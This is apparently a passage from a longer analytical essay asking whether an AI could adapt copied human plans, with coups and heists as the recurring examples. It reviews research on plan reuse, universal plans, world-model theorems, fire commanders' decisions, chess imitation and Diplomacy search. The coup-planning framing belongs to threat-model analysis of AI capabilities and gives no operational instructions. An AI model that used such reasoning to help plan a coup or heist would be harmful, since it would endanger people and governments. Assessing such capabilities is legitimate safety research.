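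Suppose an old plan for clearing out a larder lists 30 pairs of ingredients, such as rice and noodles, and has a separate step for throwing away each ingredient. Cooking can start only after the disposals. The new goal is to cook several dishes, each of which needs at least one ingredient from its own list, and to have at least one ingredient from each pair left over for testing. Someone planning from scratch can easily do this by throwing nothing away and starting to cook. Someone who wants to keep as many of the old steps as possible must cancel exactly one disposal in each pair, choosing them so that every dish can still be cooked. There are 2<sup>30</sup>, or roughly a billion, ways to choose. A clever method could rule out many of them at once, but no known method is fast for every set of dishes.

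The extra work comes entirely from trying to preserve the old plan. There can be good reasons to preserve it, for example if other people have already made arrangements around it, but the planner shouldn't expect this to save any thinking.

### Finding the right old plan

A planner also has to choose which old plan to reuse and decide which objects in the new problem correspond to those in the old one. If each problem has eight interchangeable blocks, there are 40,320 ways to pair them up. Nebel and Koehler show that finding the pairing that makes the most goal facts agree is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This can be true even when planning is easy, as when the goal is to build several stacks of blocks and a workable plan can be found quickly. A planner that insisted on the best match could therefore spend longer searching for it than it would have spent planning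 from scratch.

The researchers also timed two existing programs. One, called SPA, adapted stored plans to build a stack of eight blocks. When the stored problems differed from the new one only in the number of blocks, adapting the old plan never took longer than making a new one. When the blocks also started in different arrangements, adapting sometimes took longer, and in the hardest series it could take more than five times as long. SPA does much better with its special guidance for handling blocks, but the researchers had switched that off, so the timings show how it performed without knowledge of the subject.

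With the other program, MRL, reuse was always slower for blocks but saved time for an email system. The objects in an email system are of different kinds, such as messages and mailboxes, so there were few sensible ways to match old objects to new ones.

Historical plans are probably more like the email system in this respect, because a general is easy to tell from a judge. The difficulty returns when there are forty colonels and the old plan depended on one of them. A system could also settle for a rough match, which takes much less work to find, but Nebel and Koehler point out that a poorer match may leave more of the plan to change.

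### When reuse does save work

*Case-based planning* (Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann, 2006) reports that several studies found derivational analogy solved problems faster than the planners it was built on. Derivational analogy stores the reason for each decision in the old plan and checks whether it still holds in the new problem. For example, the old plan might have a courier drive straight off because there was nothing else to fetch. If the new problem has a locked door, the courier must fetch a key first, so the planner reconsiders that decision.

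Tsz-Chiu Au, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and Dana Nau showed in 2002 that this method isn't conservative, meaning it doesn't try to keep as many old steps as possible. The proof that reuse can be harder than planning therefore doesn't apply to it, and so doesn't conflict with the measurements. But the method still isn't guaranteed to save work, because the argument about adding one goal at a time covers every way of changing a plan. That argument is also consistent with the measurements, since a method can be fast on the problems people give it and slow on others.

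The bigger limitation for copying from the written record is that derivational analogy needs the reasons behind a plan, which histories seldom record. Cox and colleagues say that when only finished plans are available, it is more suitable to adapt the plan itself to the differences between the old and new situations. Most programs that do this rely on rules written for one subject, as CHEF did for cooking.

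De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, looked for conditions under which reuse is provably cheap. They objected that a worst-case analysis includes old plans that don't help at all, whereas people who reuse plans assume that similar problems have similar solutions. They therefore measured the difficulty by two numbers, the size n of the whole problem and a smaller number k that describes how much the plan has to change. They count reuse as tractable if the time needed grows no faster than

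$$f(k)\,n^c$$

where c is a constant. The function f may grow extremely fast, but if k stays small, a large problem is still manageable.

Adapting an old plan can be intractable even when it needs only a few extra steps. If there are 1,000 possible actions, there are a quadrillion sequences of just five. The search is easier when only a few different actions are available for the additions, even if each can be used many times. Four such actions can lead to at most 65 different states from any one starting point, few enough for a program to check them all, because only the order in which each was last used can affect the result.

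This result covers adding steps before and after an old plan, or before and after an unbroken stretch of it. In the basic version, the steps added before the old plan must recreate the exact situation in which it began. If the courier can also drive back and return the key, the courier could take the key, drive out, unlock the door, drive back, return the key and then follow the old three-step plan exactly. This takes eight steps where five would do. It works only because the courier can restore the old situation, which is often impossible where people are involved.

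Adding steps in the middle of a plan remains hard in general, even when there are few additions and only one kind of action to add, because the planner still has to decide where they go. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five places in a plan of 1,000 steps. A plan of 20 steps has only 21 gaps, so there are 20,349 ways to choose five of them, and a computer could check them all very quickly if it could work out what each version would do. Most written plans are about this short, so for them the number of possible repairs may be less of an obstacle than knowing whether a repair would work.

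### An answer for every situation

A system could avoid repairing old plans if it had a stored response for every situation it might meet. Schoppers (1987) proposed something close to this in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. A universal plan is a policy that gives an action for each state, so the robot can respond to whatever has happened, including sabotage, without deciding on a whole sequence in advance.

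If the courier can drive back as well as out, the following list would be enough. The courier checks it after every action and follows the first line that applies.

1. If the parcel is inside the office, stop.
2. If you and the parcel are both at the depot, load it.
3. If you and the key are both at the depot, take it.
4. If you are at the depot, drive to the office.
5. If the door is locked and you have the key, unlock it.
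6. If the door is unlocked and the parcel is in the van, carry it in.
7. Otherwise, drive back to the depot.

A locked door no longer makes the plan fail, even if the courier doesn't know about it before leaving, because the list always includes taking the key. Only the writer of the list needs foresight, to make sure it won't send the courier back and forth forever. In Schoppers's proposal, a planning program does that work in advance by constructing the universal plan from descriptions of what the actions do.

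Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that such plans would usually be far too large. A set of n yes-or-no facts can describe 2<sup>n</sup> situations, so ten facts give 1,024 situations and 30 give about a billion. With 300 facts, which isn't many for an office building, there are more situations than atoms in the observable universe.

But the author has less to write than the count implies. The delivery involves eight facts, which gives 256 combinations, but most are impossible, such as those that put the courier in two places at once. Seven lines cover all 24 possible situations because most lines ignore most of the facts. Schoppers claimed that a universal plan could be compact in this way, and the dispute was about how often the world is regular enough for that.

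Later mathematical work supports Ginsberg, at least for planning problems in general. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) distinguished three levels of completeness, which are roughly standards for how reliably a universal plan must reach the goal when that is possible. They proved that universal plans that are both reasonably small and quick to use can't meet even the weakest standard for every problem, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* points out that dropping either requirement makes even the strongest standard trivial to meet, because a system with unlimited storage can look up the answer in a huge table, and one with unlimited time can store almost nothing and work out the answer whenever it has to act.

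The no-prediction reading of the claim about copying is in much the same position, because it needs a template for every case where the system has to choose. The theorems don't rule this reading out for a particular task, which may be as regular as the delivery, but they do mean that its defenders have to show that the task is regular rather than just point to how much text a model has read.

### A plan with twenty steps

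A rough calculation shows how much depends on being able to repair a plan. Suppose an old plan has 20 steps and each has a 0.9 chance of fitting the new situation unchanged. If the steps are independent, meaning that whether one fits makes no difference to the chances for the others, the chance that the whole plan fits is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

On average two steps won't fit. Now suppose the system can repair four in five of the misfits locally, without disturbing the rest of the plan. Each step then has a 0.9 chance of fitting and a further 0.1 × 0.8 chance of not fitting but being repairable, so the chance for the whole plan is

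$$(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8)^{20} = 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If the system could repair only half of the misfits, its probability of success would be 0.36. If it could repair 19 in 20, the probability would be 0.90. Nobody has measured these probabilities for coups or heists, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that a system with a good stock of plans would usually fail at long tasks if it couldn't repair those plans, and could often succeed with the same stock if it were moderately good at repairing them.

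Independence is a strong assumption, because steps often share a cause of failure. A change of government, for example, might make five of them obsolete at once. Shared causes make failures cluster, which can raise the chance that the whole plan fits. If the 20 steps either all fit or all fail, the plan fits with probability 0.9. But when it doesn't fit, no working steps remain to build a repair around, and the system has to plan again from the beginning.

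Repairs can also interfere with one another, as they did in CHEF's fish with peanuts. Suppose each successful repair has a one-in-five chance of upsetting another step, which then needs repairing with the same odds. The chance that the whole plan works falls from 0.67 to about 0.62. The drop is fairly small because the plan starts with only about two misfits. It would be larger in a plan whose steps depended closely on one another.

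An opponent poses a more serious problem. The calculation is based on accidental misfits that could affect any step, but a defender who has read the plan will change the steps that matter most and try to make them hard to repair. Both the 0.9 and the four in five would then be too high.

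## Whether adapting a plan requires predicting consequences

An old plan with twenty steps will usually need some repairs before it works in a new place, so whether copying is enough depends on how a system makes them. The system may not need to predict what each change would lead to. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, have proved two theorems that appear to suggest it does, showing that an agent which copes well with enough different situations must contain a world model. But an agent can contain a world model without using it, and experienced people often make urgent decisions without consciously looking ahead.

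### Coping with changed conditions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that make a single decision after their surroundings have changed. They measured performance by regret, the gap between an agent's average result and that of the best possible policy. For example, if the best policy would save a delivery firm an average of 15 minutes a trip and the firm's own policy saves 12, its regret is 3 minutes.

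A shift is a change in the process that produces the facts a decision depends on. Richens and Everitt used local shifts, which alter one variable without taking the others into account, for instance by fixing its value. They also allowed mixtures, in which each shift happens with a given probability. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies but can't practise under the new conditions.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't make random decisions to see what happens. To keep judging which patients are most at risk, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A causal model contains this kind of information. It describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so we can use it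 to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local shifts, one can recover from its policy the full causal model of everything that affects its success. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret for each shift.

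Their method is to look for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a delivery firm has to choose between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge saves 20 minutes if it is clear and loses 30 if it is jammed. An experimenter wants to know how often the bridge is clear, but can only ask the firm which route it would take. So the experimenter says that roadworks will jam the bridge with probability q, and repeats the question for different values of q. If c is the chance that the bridge is clear on a normal day, taking it saves an average of

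$$(1-q)\,[20c-30(1-c)]-30q$$

minutes. Suppose the firm has zero regret and switches to the ring road when q passes one third. The average saving must be zero at that point, which gives c = 0.9. If the council then closes a nearby street and the switch comes at one seventh instead, c has dropped to 0.7. The experimenter has learned how closing the street affects traffic on the bridge just by asking the firm which way it would go.

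Using an old plan after something has changed means coping with a shift. But the theorem applies only to agents that can cope with local shifts in all the variables that matter, and a system with one plan and one changed fact might already have a template that covers the change. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, as when the firm's choice of route has no effect on whether the bridge is jammed. This restriction matters for coups and heists, where each step is meant to change the situation for the next, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove it.

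### Working out a world model from choices

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers actions that change the environment. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states and actions. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and these chances never change. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so it is a poor model of a coup, where some mistakes can't be undone.

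The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can combine several of these into a sequence of subgoals, or allow a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent's failure rate, δ, is its regret as a proportion. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6.

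In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a vending machine drops a packet 70% of the time when a robot presses its button. The experimenter, who doesn't know this figure, gives the robot a goal it can meet either by ringing a bell and then getting at most k packets from ten presses, or by waving a flag and then getting more than k. For each k from 0 to 10, the experimenter asks what the robot would do first. For k near the middle of this range, the chances of success are as follows.

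| k | Ring the bell, then at most k packets | Wave the flag, then more than k packets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot waves the flag for every k up to 6 and rings the bell from 7 on. The experimenter divides 7 by 10, the number of presses, and estimates that the machine works 70% of the time. The robot doesn't have to press the button during the questioning, because its first action shows which option it has chosen.

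A less reliable robot gives a rougher estimate. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may choose an option with at least half the chance of the better one. It could ring the bell at 6 or still wave the flag at 7, but it couldn't ring at 5 or wave at 8. The switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

In general, if P is the true chance of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

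$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where n is the greatest depth at which the agent keeps its failure rate to δ. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because the first action is one subgoal and each press adds two, one for making the press and one for its result. For the robot with a failure rate of 0.5, the formula allows an error of about 0.20. With 1,000 presses it would allow only 0.02. An agent that often fails must therefore still contain precise information if it can pursue long enough sequences.

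The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the machine worked only 1% of the time, the same robot with 1,000 presses could be wrong by 0.0045, nearly half the true probability. An agent can meet the theorem's standard while predicting unlikely outcomes poorly, even though a plan may depend on them.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula could not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. So the method can work with agents that fail at some goals, at least in a small artificial environment.

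### Goals that take one step

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices don't narrow down what any of the transition probabilities could be. For example, if the robot at the vending machine only has to get a packet with its next action, it needs to know that pressing the button works better than kicking the machine, but that could be true whether pressing works 90% of the time or 2%.

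This result helps the case for copying, because a template can turn a long task into a series of immediate ones. The courier with the seven-line list doesn't have to know why the key comes before the drive. Completing a delivery of several steps this way may look like the competence the theorem requires. But Richens and colleagues' proof assumes an agent that does well at a whole family of goals, while the list covers only one delivery and has no instructions for taking the parcel elsewhere.

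The family of goals can be fairly small. The theorem refers to every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only about as many goals as there are values of k. People don't usually write plans for goals like these, so a large collection of ordinary plans wouldn't necessarily cover them.

### Agents that choose at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observed settings and to agents that make random choices. For agents that make random choices, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, the robot could toss a coin to decide between the bell and the flag. It would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, without any information about how often the machine works.

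Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the original proof, each option contains many sequences, one for every order in which the packets could fall. Cifuentes showed that a choice between two sequences is enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with one that its regret be low on average across a set of tests. Nayebi also found that yes-or-no bets reveal less about agents that can't see the whole state. The right bet is the same whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance of happening, so a correct bet doesn't show which it is. To find the actual figure, an experimenter has to offer the agent a series of choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

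When an agent can't see everything, doing well may also require memory. Suppose two lumps of dough look identical, but one has a 90% chance of being ready in ten minutes and the other a 10% chance, because the baker started them at different times. An agent that doesn't distinguish them must give the same answer for both about whether they will be ready. Its average loss over the two is at least 44% by Nayebi's measure, which compares an agent's success with the best possible. The same problem arises in a coup, where an ally's silence could mean hesitation or betrayal, depending on what happened earlier.

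Nayebi notes that agents need not register differences that their tasks never test, so the variety of tasks matters. An agent that can predict what each action will do next time may still be unable to work out what would have happened on a past occasion if it had acted differently, which is often what someone trying to learn from a failed plan wants to know.

### Having a model without consulting it

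None of these theorems shows that an agent predicts anything when it acts. Suppose an engineer works out the robot's best first action for every k and stores the answers in a list. When the experimenter asks about k = 6, the robot looks up the answer and waves the flag. The experimenter can still recover the 70% from the robot's choices, because the list contains that information, but the robot hasn't predicted what waving the flag would lead to.

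Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General agents need world models*, their conference poster, uses the slogan "Agents = World models", which is easy to mistake for the stronger claim that agents plan with their world models.

The theorems therefore don't rule out the no-prediction reading in principle, since a large enough collection of templates could work like the engineer's list. An engineer could gather the information for that list by testing a vending machine for an afternoon, but nobody can test an army's loyalty to its president in the same way. Books about other armies can supply general tendencies, which may be enough for some decisions, but a system that coped well with many different changes in a particular capital would need information that those books don't contain.

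A system could get some of the information it needs to adapt a plan by observing its surroundings. Richens and colleagues discuss the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from responding to it directly. Pengi, a program that played a video game without looking ahead, worked similarly. By observing, a system can learn that a door is locked, but not what would happen if it took an action that it has never tried and nobody has described.

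### What fire commanders do

People also have to adapt general knowledge to particular situations, and they don't always predict consequences when they do. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers chose 32 difficult or unusual incidents, most of them fires, and identified 156 points in the officers' accounts at which an officer could have done at least two different things.

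At 127 of these decision points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options at 18 points (12%) and had to construct a new course of action at 11 (7%). They made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute. They often said they hadn't made a decision, and the interviewers had to suggest what else the officers might have done.

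The officers rarely recalled a particular earlier case. The researchers found only three decisions in which one did, including one in which an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Usually, the officers knew what to do and what to expect from a general pattern they had formed over many past fires. Using such a pattern is closer to what a language model might learn from thousands of similar texts than to copying a single plan, although the officers had learned from real fires.

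If the situation matched the pattern well, the officer simply acted, but if the match was doubtful, the officer often imagined carrying out the action first and looked for problems. In one case, a driver was trapped in a crashed car, and the standard method was to cut it open with hydraulic tools. The officer noticed that the roof supports had broken, and imagined removing the roof and lifting the driver out. He went through the movements in his mind at least twice, found no problem, and ordered his crew to carry out the rescue, which worked.

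Another officer had to rescue a woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. He imagined attaching the usual harness, realised that turning her to fit it would be dangerous, and rejected it. He rejected a strap for similar reasons, then chose a belt that firefighters wear on ladders. He decided in less than a minute, but he hadn't foreseen that a belt made to fit over heavy coats would be too loose on her. She slipped through it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised afterwards that he could have used an ordinary rope.

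This officer was adapting familiar equipment to an unfamiliar position, much as the local-prediction reading describes. His predictions helped him reject two poor options but didn't show him everything that could go wrong with the third.

Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, includes this kind of mental simulation in his general account, the recognition-primed decision model. A person recognises a situation as typical, recalls a typical action and evaluates it by imagining the result. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* adds that experts often imagine the result but don't always need to. If they find a problem, they change the action, reconsider the situation or try the next action they know.

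A familiar pattern can also help someone notice that a plan is failing. In one burning house, an officer sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire, but it had less effect than usual. The house was also becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire had been in the basement. He knew from experience what the water should do, so he could recognise a problem without understanding it, and leaving made sense under almost any explanation. A system following a template could likewise stop when the results aren't what the template led it to expect, but only where stopping is safe, which it usually isn't for people who have started a coup.

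The officers relied less on recognition when the situation was unfamiliar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, lasted about a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. It accounted for 22 of the 156 decisions. The officers compared options or constructed new ones in 12 of those 22 (55%) and in 17 of the other 134 (13%). At the oil fire they also had more time and consulted one another, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect this pattern if people follow templates until none fits.

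All these figures come from what officers remembered and could put into words, and the researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. An officer might also have predicted something without being aware of it. The 81% is therefore good evidence that experts can make decisions without deliberate comparison, but weaker evidence that they predicted nothing.

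### Learning to experiment from other people's records

A system might learn to predict by copying, so the two are not necessarily alternatives. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues found that learners that could only observe during training could still acquire strategies for finding out what causes what. The learners could use these strategies when they were later able to act, particularly if the training data included explanations.

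Suppose a learner reads many accounts of people working out which switch controls a lamp. In each account, someone changes one switch, leaves the others alone and watches the lamp. The learner could memorise which switch worked in each house, but that would not help in the next one. It could also copy the way these people got their information, by changing one switch at a time, and use it to find the right switch in a house that nobody had written about.

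A learner can experiment with switches without predicting consequences at first, because it can try one without expecting anything in particular. After trying them, it knows what each switch does and can choose one for its effect. A system trained only to imitate might therefore end up predicting consequences, so having learned from text doesn't show that a system can't predict them.

Lampinen and colleagues say that learners often do much better when they can intervene during training than when they only observe, and that confounding remains a problem. Confounding means that two things occur together because of some third thing, so a learner may mistake one for the cause of the other. For example, if people in the records only try the switches after dark, when they also close the curtains, a learner might think that closing the curtains turns on the lamp. The researchers used simplified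 settings and leave open whether agents could learn such strategies without those simplifications.

### Which reading survives

Adapting a plan doesn't always require predicting consequences. A template can include the necessary change, or a system can recognise a familiar problem and apply the usual remedy. A system could therefore plausibly adapt plans without prediction when tasks are regular and well documented, especially if it can stop safely when something unexpected happens. But this doesn't explain how plans are adapted in general, because it requires a suitable template whenever something changes, and even officers with decades of experience sometimes had none.

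The local-prediction reading, that adapting a plan requires a few predictions about that plan, is the most plausible. It matches the behavior of the fire commanders, who usually acted on familiar patterns and imagined the results when a pattern didn't quite fit. It is also compatible with the theorems, because a system can make a few predictions about one plan without having a model of everything.

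But a system that could reliably make such repairs across many goals and many kinds of change would come close to meeting the theorems' conditions, and would then contain much of the information needed to plan from scratch. Richens and colleagues point out that a good enough world model can be used to find a policy for any well-defined goal in the same environment. The system would still have to search through long sequences of actions, and small errors in its predictions would add up. So it might be good at repairs but poor at whole plans. That would be a limit on how well it used its information, and further training might remove it.

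The familiar-means reading also survives, but only because it allows the system to predict as much as it likes.

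## How far recombining human examples can go

A system with more examples has fewer gaps to fill by predicting consequences. Researchers have tested how far examples alone can take a system, mostly in games, where they can compare a program that only copies people with one that also looks ahead. Copying works better than one might expect, since an imitator can beat everyone it learned from. It works much worse when the examples come from experts or when opponents plan.

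### Beating every teacher

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, built like language models, on chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. For each network, they left out games by players above a chosen rating, a measure of playing strength. The training data contained only each game's moves and result, not the board positions or the rules, and the networks learned to predict how the record continued.

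The network trained only on players rated 1,000 or below played at about 1,500, and so did the one with a limit of 1,300. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when an imitator outperforms everyone it imitates. The network with a limit of 1,500 didn't achieve transcendence.

The improvement comes from a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the rest spread their choices evenly over six bad ones. A network that copies these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time. But whoever runs the network can lower its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its likeliest choice. In the usual method, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them all to add up to one, so the best move now has a probability of

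$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times 0.1^2}\approx 0.73$$

Near a temperature of zero, the network almost always plays its most probable move. It gives bad moves lower probabilities because different players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an imitator can't beat its best teacher without lowering the temperature, because otherwise its results are the average of its teachers' results. Lowering the temperature made a large difference in a few positions and little in most, as expected if amateurs play reasonably until they blunder.

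Taking the majority view of many human examples can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If every handbook from the 1960s assumes that plotters can control the news through one television station, a model trained on a hundred of them will be no more accurate on this point than a model trained on one.

The vote also helps less when the model learns from stronger players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player doesn't play like a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, but they could compare only positions that occur often, mostly in openings and endgames.

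Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate players of particular strengths, fits this pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest version seems to outplay the people it imitates. The version that imitates players rated 1,900 to 1,999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, programs that imitate top players have only reached the middle of the expert range.

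Jacob and colleagues then added a search through possible moves. With suitable settings, the searching versions won more than 85% of their games against the plain imitators. Search also made Maia better at predicting human moves. The gain was largest for strong players, for whom accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, compared with 51.1% to 51.3% for weak players. This makes sense if the strong players had been looking ahead. An imitator is trained on the moves that their thinking produced in some positions, but has to extrapolate to what the same thinking would produce in others.

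Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways an imitator can outdo its teachers. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about invented people and places. They first confirmed the voting effect. When each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model got more than 80% right.

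The model can also learn from the right expert on each subject. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that copies what it reads about law will mostly copy lawyers. This works only if people write mainly about what they understand. That may not be true of heists, since journalists and screenwriters write much of the material about them.

Finally, a model might join facts that no single expert knows. If one expert knows that Ana works for a certain firm and another knows that the firm is in Lima, the model could infer that Ana works in Lima. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when joining facts is simpler for the model than memorising every combination. Of the three, this is the closest to recombining plans. But plans are harder to join, because carrying out one plan changes the situation in which the next begins, whereas using the fact about Ana doesn't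 change where the firm is.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model could find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Foresight in the training data

A chess program can reach grandmaster level without looking ahead during the game if it has learned from the estimates of another program that does look ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million Lichess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, use search to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds for each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing time in total. The researchers then trained a network to predict the estimates from the position and the move.

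During a game, the network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without considering how the opponent might reply. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training, so it couldn't have memorised most of the answers. Its rating was lower against other programs, at 2,299, while Stockfish reached 2,713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

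So a system can act well throughout a long game without explicitly predicting consequences as it plays, but those predictions went into its training data. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method needs a strong engine to learn from and is unlikely to do much better than it.

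No tool can evaluate coup plans the way Stockfish evaluates chess moves. The chess network learned Stockfish's value for about 29 moves in an average position, including terrible ones, while a history of a coup describes what the plotters did and perhaps mentions an alternative. In a test with smaller networks, those that learned only Stockfish's best move in each position solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for those that learned the value of every move. Most of that difference seems to come from the larger number of training examples, which histories don't provide either.

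The network was also bad at finishing games it had nearly won. In these positions, several moves get the top rating, and the network has no record of which checkmate its earlier moves were leading to, so it may start towards one and then switch to another. This makes the game longer, and because every move carries a small chance of a mistake, the network sometimes ends up with a draw or a loss. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the winning moves.

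### One turn of looking ahead

Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, is a better comparison than chess because plotters need other people's help and chess players don't. The players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a player can hardly win without cooperating with others. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

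Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained an imitator on 46,148 online games and built a second program, SearchBot, on top of it. Each turn, SearchBot uses the imitator to list likely orders for every player, including itself. It simulates play from combinations of these orders, usually for two or three rounds of movement, with every player following the imitator after the current turn. It then estimates the final scores from the resulting position and looks for orders that do well when the other players also choose theirs carefully.

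Seven equal players would average 14.3% of the points. One SearchBot among six imitators averaged 52.7%, and one imitator among six SearchBots averaged 0.9%.

| Average score | Imitation alone | Imitation with one-turn search |
|---|---|---|
| One program against six of the other kind (Gray and colleagues) | 0.9% | 52.7% |
| Expert human against six copies of the program (Gray and colleagues) | 22.5% | 5.7% |
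| Games drawn from a mixed pool of eight programs (Jacob and colleagues) | 7.9% | 32.9% |

The human scores come from only 35 games against each program. The last row is for improved versions of both programs, and the search used there also favoured orders close to human play.

SearchBot considers only orders that the imitator rates as likely for a human player. Its advantage therefore came mostly from choosing well among familiar actions, which a template does badly. Human examples were enough in Diplomacy if the claim about copying means only that an AI can rely on familiar actions. But the game is evidence against the claim that an AI can do without prediction, because the program that never looked ahead lost badly to one that looked ahead a single turn.

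SearchBot also relied on the imitator to predict what the other players would do. It then predicted the results from the game's rules, which state exactly what happens when orders conflict. An AI planning for a real government has no such rulebook, so looking ahead might help it less.

A system might get some of this advantage by copying a planner instead of people. Gray and colleagues trained another imitator on SearchBot's own games, then trained opponents to exploit each imitator. The opponents scored at least 42% against the copy of SearchBot and at least 54% against the copy of human players. So the copy of SearchBot had some of the original's resistance to exploitation, though the researchers think SearchBot itself is much harder to exploit.

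Planning without human examples also does badly when people are involved. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Two versions of the program Diplodocus, which combines imitation, search and practice against itself, came first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA, which also uses search but had learned only from playing itself, had no chance to learn people's conventions and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

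In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in writing. Meta's program CICERO combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that it scored more than double the human average over 40 games. A later analysis, cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), found that CICERO's success came mainly from better strategy and less from its communication. The 2025 paper also introduces software that lets any language model play the full game. Such models have often also been trained with rewards, so their results can't show what copying alone achieves.

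### Three rooms

A system that recombines plans has to join pieces that no demonstrator ever joined, which researchers call stitching. Suppose a house has a kitchen, a hall and a study in a row. Some people demonstrate walking from the kitchen to the hall, and others from the hall to the study. A program learns from thousands of these walks which way to go from each room to reach each destination. Then somebody asks it to go from the kitchen to the study, a trip nobody demonstrated.

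A program might learn from examples of people walking from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the study, and then have to go from the kitchen to the study. A person would find this easy, but the program's training doesn't determine what it should do. It has only learned how to leave the kitchen when the destination is the hall. It may go the right way, or it may walk into the larder, and training it on another million walks of the same two kinds wouldn't teach it which is correct.

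Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe stitching as a form of combinatorial generalisation, because the program has seen the starting point and the destination separately but never as a pair. They argue that we shouldn't expect ordinary copying methods to do this, even with unlimited data and very large models. Their tests were like larger versions of the three rooms. They divided each environment into regions and kept every demonstration inside one of them, so a program had to work out where the regions overlapped to reach its goal (*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, 2025). The copying methods could not stitch the pieces together.

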